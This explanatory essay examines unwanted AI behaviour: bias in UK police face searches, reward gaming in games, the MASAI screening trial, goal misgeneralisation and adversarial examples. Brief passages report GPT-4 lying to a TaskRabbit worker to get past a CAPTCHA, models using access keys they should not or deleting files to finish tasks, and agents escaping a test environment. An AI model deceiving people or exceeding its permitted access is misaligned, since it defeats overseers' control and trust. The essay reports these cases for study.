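Setting the threshold high enough to eliminate false matches creates a different disparity. At a threshold of 0.90, the software missed 13 per cent of Black people who were in the database, 9 per cent of white people and 2 per cent of Asian people. A missed match may spare a suspect an arrest, but it can also deny his victim justice. Police use the same searches to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match can also leave them unidentified.

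### Counting leads

The forces judged the change by how many searches returned a possible match. This is a poor proxy for useful leads, because false matches also raise the number. With no threshold, nearly every search would return a possible match, and the software would score close to its best on this measure.

The complaint still has some basis, because some of the lost results were probably correct, though it is unclear how many. If half the people searched for were in the database, the laboratory's rates would give a possible match in about 51 per cent of searches at a threshold of 0.80 and 46 per cent at 0.90. The fall in real searches was much larger, from 56 to 14 per cent, so they must behave differently from the test.

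There are two likely reasons, and they support opposite sides. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas a face from a security camera may be dark, blurred or turned away. Poor pictures lower the scores of true matches, so a higher threshold would lose many real leads. The police database also holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test did, so the software has many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. If this is the reason, many of the lost results would have been false. To separate these effects, the police would have to record how many possible matches at each threshold turned out to be right.

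The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that at the police setting the software returned the true match in over 99 per cent of the test searches. The laboratory found rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the setting is below 0.80, the false match rates are higher than those given above. At 0.75, the false match rate for Black women was 38.5 per cent.

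The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, might have challenged the decision, but it did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the deputy commissioner said that the office had heard of it only the week before and was disappointed, because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had known of the problem for more than a year.

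### Errors out of how many

In live face recognition, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles someone on a watch list. Police in Western Australia ran a trial that scanned 905,117 faces, according to *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a post by CaraComp, a company that sells face-recognition software. The system produced 209 alerts, of which 8 were wrong. Those 8 errors are 0.0009 per cent of the faces scanned and 3.8 per cent of the alerts, so the error rate is more than 4,000 times as high when calculated from alerts.

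Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The first is useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely the system is to flag her by mistake. An officer looking at an alert needs the second to judge how likely he is to stop the wrong person, so quoting the first to reassure him is misleading.

London's Metropolitan Police has a better record on the second measure. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the force's live system were correct and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. The 10 false alerts are about 0.5 per cent of the total. This percentage depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras as well as on the software. If only a tenth as many wanted people had walked past, there would have been about 207 correct alerts and still about 10 false ones, so nearly 5 per cent of alerts would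 have been wrong.

Neither percentage shows the race of the 10 people wrongly flagged. The privacy group Big Brother Watch points out in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) that 80 per cent of them were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but this proportion is a good reason to check for one.

### From a possible match to an arrest

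The main official reply is that a match is a lead, not evidence. The Home Office says a trained operator must look at every possible match, an investigating officer then reviews it, and both must seek other evidence before the police act. The laboratory tested only the software, so its false match rates do not measure how often people are wrongly suspected. Council documents seen by Wilding and Boffey record that by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database.

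The rule offers real protection if everybody follows it, but a well-known American case shows how it can fail. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor security-camera image with his old driving-licence photograph. The match came with a written warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives had then shown a line-up containing Williams's photograph to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had watched only the video and had not seen the theft. The police held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

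The line-up mostly repeated the evidence from the software's match. The software searches a large collection for the face most like the suspect's, so any innocent person it returns will probably resemble the suspect. A witness or an officer who then compares the two faces is likely to see the same resemblance. The two visual checks in the British procedure have the same weakness, although a trained examiner may notice details that the software did not use. Evidence that doesn't depend on the person's appearance, such as a fingerprint or proof that he was in another town, is a much stronger check.

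Such arrests have continued. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports on a $10 million lawsuit against police in Fargo, North Dakota, over a woman's arrest after a false match. The police deny wrongdoing. In Britain, Big Brother Watch lists the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, as wrongful.

### What the police inspectorate found

In November 2025, shortly before the laboratory's results became public, the Home Secretary commissioned the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to review how the police use these searches. The government also wanted the review to consider whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026 in *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the algorithm's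 bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, which leaves open the possibility that it had. Forces often kept too little information to show how they used the searches or what the searches achieved.

The inspectors found that the human safeguard was unreliable. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to confirm a match, but some less experienced ones did not. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, the inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately as a result. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, published at the same time, about a third did not know that a match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identity. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

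National rules require each force to audit 1 per cent of its search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, 2 had audited the correct number and 10 had audited more. Seven had appointed no auditor, 2 had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. With so little checking, the lack of reported wrongful arrests in 2025 is weak evidence that none happened.

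*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the HMICFRS press release that accompanied the report, calls the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when police use them appropriately. They let officers identify a suspect in seconds and reduce the need to circulate people's pictures in the media. The inspectorate did not recommend abandoning them, and its 16 recommendations are mostly about law, training, records and supervision. This fits the third view, that changing the software would fix only part of the problem.

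### Old software and its replacement

Defenders of face recognition can also object that the test reveals little about current technology. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020, and Biometric Update reports that the company has since reached version 5.9, with improvements that NIST has recorded. This objection is a sound defence of newer algorithms, but it is less useful for defending the police, who were still using the 2020 version.

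The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it separately, and the Home Office says that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". That wording leaves room for doubt, because much the same was true of false matches from the old Cognitec algorithm. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in Cognitec's false match rates not statistically significant, although the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white people. At 0.90 there were no false matches. The police chose not to keep a setting that largely removed the old software's bias in false matches.

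Idemia's algorithm may well allow a better compromise, with fewer misses at a setting that treats groups alike, but the police were not yet relying on it. The Home Office had planned to begin operational tests in early 2026, but in November Big Brother Watch said that forces were still using the biased algorithm, and Biometric Update described Idemia's as part of a planned national system. The inspectorate recommended that the Home Office establish that system by December 2027. The Home Office says the test results will inform the new system's settings, so somebody will again have to decide how many missed suspects to accept in order to avoid one false match.

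## The view that these are ordinary engineering faults

The fourth view of unwanted behaviour is that most of the cases in games, hospitals and police forces are ordinary engineering faults and hold no special lesson about objectives. Engineers in every field find a fault, adjust something and carry on. Police chiefs, for example, reduced the bias in their face searches by changing a single number, and they could have kept the improvement if they had accepted fewer leads.

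### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, with people and organisations staying in control of it. They argue that a system has to do well at unimportant work before anybody trusts it with important work. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They also discuss the circling boat, and think that agents built that way will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations.

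Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that developers have far more power over a neural network than anyone has over a person. They can inspect and change every parameter, choose everything the network is trained on, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. A critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding how it works inside. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had every parameter of their networks and still could not tell what else the networks had learned besides the asthma pattern.

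Some critics add that the game cases are out of date. The boat had only its score to learn from, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can usually tell that somebody who asks for a race wants the boat to finish. This removes one cause of trouble, the system's lack of information about what people meant. But a system may understand an instruction and still not act on it. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models working on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys they shouldn't or delete files to succeed.

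Narayanan and Kapoor have restated their view several times. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that alignment (making systems pursue what people want) is only one part of a broad set of defences, and that resilience is the most neglected part. Narayanan also rejects the label of sceptic. He told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that AI may prove as transformative as electricity. Belrose and Pope made their estimate in 2023, so it does not account for what language models have done since.

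These writers mostly oppose predictions of catastrophe or sudden upheaval, which go well beyond the weak claim. Some of their own work supports the weak claim. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a February 2026 paper, written with Stephan Rabanser, on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most tasks in future will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. If he expects specification to occupy most of the workforce, he can't think it is easy, though he may well think it is normal work.

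### Failures without a denominator

Lists of failures are a poor guide to how often systems fail. Krakovna's public list held about 60 examples by 2020, but nobody knows how many agents researchers had trained by then. Suppose they had trained n agents, that a share p of these gamed their specification, and that people noticed and submitted a share r of the cases. The list would then contain about

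n × p × r

examples. If n was 100,000, a list of 60 means that p × r = 0.0006. If people submitted every case, only 6 agents in 10,000 gamed their specification. If they submitted one case in 100, then 6 agents in 100 did. The list would look the same either way.

This objection is valid when someone uses such a list to argue that gaming is common. It does not affect the weak claim, since one well-documented case is enough to support it. The objection also does not apply to studies that report how many systems or games they tested, such as the US standards institute's test of 189 face-recognition algorithms and the cyclic adversary's 1,000 games against one version of KataGo. Those results do not depend on which cases people remember.

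The evidence on how often reward gaming happens is mostly testimony. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. These developers have trained a great many agents, so their view deserves some weight. But an agent may not find a loophole that exists, and developers probably remember surprising training runs better than dull ones.

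### Prototypes and products

Most of the faults also did no harm outside a laboratory. None of the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected concerns a commercial product that customers were using. The boat raced only in a benchmark, and the neural networks that might have sent asthmatic patients home were never used to decide anyone's treatment. A sceptic can fairly say that testing worked as intended.

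The argument works best for faults that anyone can see, because low-stakes tests reveal a fault only if they measure what it affects. A robot that steals paperclips will do so in front of its owners in its first test. The cost-prediction tool, by contrast, was already helping to choose patients when outside researchers discovered that it understated the needs of Black patients. Its buyers could have checked its predictions against later bills every year and found nothing wrong. Google Photos and the police's face-search software were also in use before anyone reported their faults.

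Running a test can also be risky. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place for nuclear fusion research. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center, who had spent years perfecting their own controllers, doubted it would work, but the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

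The network controlled the plasma partly with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to use them in this way, but nobody had given the network that constraint. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again, because they feared that the machine would eventually break. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma. This fits the sceptics' description of a research prototype that was quickly and successfully repaired, but the test had already strained a real machine before the physicists asked for the change.

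A more recent case raises the same difficulty. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk describes a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which AI agents left a closed test environment and searched the internet for solutions. Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and entrepreneur, told him that the existential risk from AI is "a made-up risk", and he may be right about human extinction. But agents that get out of a test can affect other people before anyone decides to use them, so the argument that faults are caught before use is less reassuring for systems with internet access than for a boat in a video game.

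### Repairs that held and repairs that did not

Many repairs took little effort. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game Pokémon Red, gave Dharna and colleagues one of the clearest examples. The player must travel far between events that count as progress, so an agent rewarded only for those events would learn very slowly. Whidden instead rewarded his agent for seeing something new.

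1. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had already seen.
2. At each step, it compared the current screen with the stored ones.
3. If no stored screen was within a set distance, or threshold, of the current one, the agent received a reward and the program stored the new screen.

This got the agent out of its starting room quickly, but then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. Random combinations of these movements kept producing screens that counted as new, and standing there was easier than finding the way to the next town. When Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, the animations stopped earning rewards and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

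An example with invented numbers shows why such a small change was enough. If moving flowers and water changed the screen by at most 4 units, and walking into a new street changed it by 30, a threshold of 2 would reward both. Any threshold from 4 up to just below 30 would reward only the new street, so Whidden would not have needed to choose carefully. A threshold of 40 would reward neither, leaving the agent with no reward for exploring. The repair is easy when there is a wide gap between the changes the designer wants to reward and those she doesn't. If opening an important door changed the screen by only 3 units, no threshold would reward the door without also rewarding the flowers.

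Other repairs led to new problems. Once the hide-and-seek researchers had enclosed the play area, their agents learned to surf on boxes and push ramps through walls. All three defences of Go programs failed against newly trained adversaries. The StarCraft benchmark is a less certain example. Dharna and colleagues write that its agents broke out of the simulator after the researchers had dealt with the regrowing shields. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, says the escape happened in the first experiments, so it may have come before the shield problem.

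Whidden's change dealt with every small movement on the screen, including any he had not noticed. The positions that David Wu added to KataGo's training covered only particular rings, and the next adversary built a different one. The only good test of a repair is to train against the repaired system again. Whidden's repair passed, because the Pokémon agent kept training after the change and exploring was now the easiest way to earn reward.

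Sceptics can reply that all engineering is like this. Software updates introduce new bugs, and nobody concludes that software is beyond control. The comparison is fair, but the closest ordinary field is computer security, where engineers expect attackers to look for a way round every patch. Training searches for whatever raises the score, and an adversary searches for whatever makes a program lose, whereas the wind does not search for a bridge's weakest beam. If these are ordinary faults, they are more like security holes than worn parts, and a quick repair is weaker evidence that the problem is over than it would be for a worn part.

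### A screening system that worked

The sceptics' best evidence is a system that did what doctors wanted in practice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists used an AI system called Transpara to help read mammograms (breast X-rays). Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women who came for routine screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, the system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

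The main question was how many women would develop interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. The results, with figures for detection and workload from an earlier report on the trial, were:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
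| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, so with AI it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. The group with AI needed 44 per cent fewer readings and had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers per woman. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and AI support met that standard.

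A test-set score could not have shown this, because a test set contains old images with labels, and a woman whose cancer everybody missed is labelled healthy if nobody followed her up. MASAI followed women after screening, so missed cancers had time to appear. It also tested the whole procedure, including whether radiologists would trust the system too much or ignore it. It randomised women between the groups, so differences between clinics or patients could not easily explain the result.

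Interval cancer counts also help us judge how much of the extra detection was useful, which detection figures alone can't settle. Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, and finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity without helping anybody. If all 76 were harmless and we left them out, sensitivity with AI would be 262 ÷ (262 + 82), or 76 per cent, still slightly above the control group's. The true benefit probably lies between that and the published figure, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would be the most direct test.

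MASAI is a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on a proxy must go wrong in use, but it is consistent with the weak claim that a high score is no guarantee. The researchers evidently did not treat the system's earlier scores as a guarantee, since they spent years checking what happened to the patients. They also kept at least one radiologist on every examination, so the result is no evidence for letting the system work alone. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so a hospital elsewhere would still have reason to check for the kind of shortcut that pneumonia networks learned.

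### Two stories that changed in the telling

Some well-known evidence for unwanted behaviour is weaker than people assume. Teachers of machine learning often tell a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones. It had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

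Versions of the story disagree about the details, including which pictures were sunny, and nobody has confirmed a source for it. The writer Gwern calls it an urban legend in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011). Something like it may have happened, since the mistake is plausible, but the evidence that systems learn shortcuts doesn't depend on it. Zech and colleagues documented a similar failure with chest X-rays, and readers can check their methods.

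The second story did happen, but popular accounts left out much of what people contributed. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help. When a website blocked it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. In reasoning that the worker couldn't see, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

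Dharna and colleagues found from the technical report that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring somebody, although the press had presented GPT-4 as hiring a human on its own initiative. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher clicked the links, typed the text and nudged the model when it got stuck, but the lie came from GPT-4 itself. ARC concluded that GPT-4 was not reliable enough to replicate itself. The episode is therefore good evidence that the model could deceive somebody in conversation, but only weak evidence that it could plan and carry out such a scheme alone.

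Success stories can lose the same kind of detail. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. Google disclosed in its post that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, but did not make clear whether people had restarted or corrected the agents during the final run, or how many attempts the agents had needed.

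### How far to trust the collected accounts

Many of the cases in games come from *AI Finds A Way*, so it matters how Dharna and colleagues checked them. Of their 26 accounts, 16 were new and 10 came from published papers, posts and interviews. They generally took the new accounts from the scientists who had done the work and quoted them directly, and they listed the origin of every story. For some of the published cases, they asked the original researchers for more details. They also promised to let contributors read the paper before the final version came out. They mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave, but made an exception for GPT-4's.

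These checks make it unlikely that a story is invented, as the tank story may be. They are less effective against exaggeration, because the person who remembers an experiment is usually the person who ran it, and nobody repeated the experiments for the collection. Some details are doubtful, including the order of events in StarCraft and how much of their caution the NetHack programs learned themselves.

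A first-hand account cannot always establish a cause either. In one experiment, researchers trained two simulated robots while a third program, the adversary, pushed against their joints. The adversary received more reward when one robot, the favourite, did much better than the other. The researchers had hoped it would create useful challenges for the weaker robot, but it apparently learned to tell the two apart and pushed the weaker one harder. They suggested that the adversary recognised each robot from the situations that robot got into, but they never worked out the full mechanism.

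The way Dharna and colleagues gathered their accounts also limits what the collection can show about frequency. Their public call asked for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and they approached researchers they already knew had such a story. They write that the collection demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is commonplace, but it can't, because they invited no accounts of uneventful training. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin, so that others can see which ones never reported a result. A similar register of training runs, with the designers' intentions written down in advance, would provide the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate, and would make it easier to tell unwanted behaviour from behaviour that is merely surprising.

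## Was the objective wrong, or what was learned from it?

Someone who finds a system behaving badly needs to rewrite the objective if it was wrong. If the objective was sound but the system learned the wrong thing from it, she needs different training data, more varied training situations, or tests that would have exposed the fault. Choosing the wrong remedy can waste effort, since more training would not have made the CoastRunners boat return to the race. It can also do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates how good those results are. Better predictions will help if poor predictions caused the agent's mistakes, but if its estimates of what is good are skewed, better predictions will make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

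The usual way to tell the two faults apart is to score the unwanted behaviour by the objective used in training, as in the earlier discussion of CoastRunners. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes this test in a footnote. A high score means that the objective allowed the behaviour. If the system did well in training but its score falls sharply in a new situation, it probably learned the wrong rule.

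### A coin that moved

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that researchers built to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game and describes its rules. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character takes it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so there are far too many to memorise.

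Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin, until it could reliably get to the end. They then moved the coin from the end of the level to random places within reach and tested the agent without further training. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct on every training level. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

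An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its score does not fall to zero. In a later experiment of the same kind, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may reflect only the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent's reward hardly changed, so it had evidently been running into coins by accident. A "low" score in this test therefore means low compared with the score of an agent that heads for the coin.

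Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead of the intended goal. To check whether it was heading for the wall at the end of the level, they made that wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Their training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference, so the critic had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part of the agent that chooses actions.

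Two groups largely fixed the problem by making a small change to the training levels, without changing the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

An agent can learn a substitute goal even if that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

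### A wrong goal or a lost skill

A system can score badly because it has the wrong goal or because it has lost its competence, so a low score alone doesn't show which has happened. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it doesn't know at the start. In training, a second player often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck in one part of the map. When they instead had the second player visit the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it expertly round the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

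Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralisation, which requires the system to keep the abilities needed for the intended task. Shah and colleagues count an ability as present if a little extra training or a change of instructions quickly brings it out. The definition does not require the system to have a desire or to represent a goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more mathematical version, which compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path if an agent was heading for some goal, averaged over many possible goals. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability if a mere device produced it by reacting to its immediate surroundings, averaged over many possible devices. A system has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

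p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They tested this on artificial paths through a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was responsible for paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route. The method clearly separated the two kinds of failure, but the researchers concede that it soon becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to list the possible goals.

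Sometimes we can't apply the scoring test because we don't know how training would have scored the behaviour. OpenAI used human judgements to train its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its judges to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the objective was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the judges would have disagreed. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided, which seems right.

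### Equal scores, different models

In CoinRun, two goals fit the training levels equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure can produce many models with equal scores on held-out data, and arbitrary details determine which one it returns. One such detail is the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting parameters and other chance elements of training.

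One of their examples needs no neural network. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infectious person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infections grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

so data from the first weeks reveal only this difference. Suppose that the rate is 0.2. This fits β = 0.3 and D = 10, but it fits β = 0.7 and D = 2 equally well. In the first case, each patient infects 3 others on average, and about 30 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak. In the second, each patient infects 1.4 others, and the peak stays below 5 per cent. A forecaster who judged the two versions by how well they matched the early data would have no reason to prefer either.

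D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on a standard set of 3,712 examples and on 287 examples from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera, and an increase that large would occur by chance only about 7 times in 1,000. Two copies gave equally reliable probabilities of disease on the four familiar types of camera but differed markedly in reliability on the new one. A clinic that bought one of the copies could not have used the standard test to predict how it would behave with a different camera.

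This variation between copies can help identify the cause of a defect. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where a model has to use a misleading feature to get the best score on the training data. One of their examples is a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In a structural failure, every well-trained copy should have the same defect. If the copies' defects differ, the training data left the choice open, and a designer may be able to rule out the bad versions without losing accuracy. For instance, the researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, and the versions relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time information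 scored just as well on the ordinary test, so at least that shortcut was unnecessary.

But a defect shared across training runs doesn't prove that the objective required it. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin whichever random seed Langosco and colleagues used, although going for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training. The learning method evidently favoured the simpler rule every time.

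Published comparisons of medical models may also be less certain than they look. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to an earlier method for estimating how often researchers wrongly claim that a new model is better. Including it means that a claim of superiority needs stronger evidence.

### Features that people cannot see

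Image classifiers have another weakness that is harder to categorise. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these errors arise because classifiers respond to faint patterns that really do predict the label. Researchers had previously tended to treat such errors as flaws in the classifier or accidents of limited data.

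They define a feature f as any rule that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when E[y × f(x)] is greater than zero, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to each image. Training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

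To find out whether useful features that are not robust exist in real photographs, they ran the following experiment.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training image, for example a dog, chose a class at random, for example "cat", and altered the image slightly until the classifier called it a cat.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat". To a person, it was still a dog with the wrong label.
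4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The second classifier learned something useful from the alterations, which should not have happened if they had merely exploited flaws in the first. It scored 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score about 10 per cent and normal training scored 95.3. On a set of larger photographs, training on the altered images scored 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 for normal training.

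*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) suggests a partial explanation, which is that the alterations might contain faint traces of features that people can see. Goh calculates that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 percentage points on the larger photographs, which leaves most of the result unexplained. The traces are also a less likely explanation for a second version of the experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues gave all the images of one class the same wrong label, so that every dog was labelled a cat. The visible features of these images then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the new classifiers still scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the larger photographs.

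The main reply is about how widely the explanation applies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that exploit quirks of a particular classifier rather than patterns in the data. A new classifier trained on these images does not learn to recognise ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images can exist alongside ones that exploit real patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether the invisible features are generally useful, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose descriptions of images from them alone.

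The experiment establishes that at least some adversarial errors come from patterns that accuracy rewards. A designer who wants the classifier to ignore these patterns has to include that wish in the objective. Adversarial training does this by minimising

E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where L measures the classifier's error and δ is any permitted small change to the image. The classifier then has to do well on the worst version of each picture. Nakkiran's bugs are different, because the original objective gave the classifier no reason to have them.

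### Five cases compared

The scoring test gives clear answers for some of the cases in games and medicine, but not for all of them.

| Unwanted behaviour | Score in training | Score where the behaviour is unwanted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles for points | High | High, since it is the same game | Wrong objective |
| The robot hand hovers in front of the object | High, since the judges approved | High, as long as the judges see the same view | Wrong objective |
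| The pneumonia model rates asthma as low risk | High | High for patients who get the usual care, but low if the hospital sends them home | Wrong objective, though different data would also help |
| The X-ray network recognises the hospital | High | Low at an outside hospital | Wrong rule learned, though the training mix rewarded it |
| KataGo loses a ring of stones | High | Low, since it loses the game | Wrong learning |

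KataGo's objective was to win, and it lost the game because it lost the ring. It misjudges a rare kind of position and then plays sensible moves elsewhere on the board. This is a loss of skill, although a much narrower one than the agent showed when researchers turned its view upside down. It is not a good example of goal misgeneralisation, because letting the ring die does not help KataGo do some other task well.

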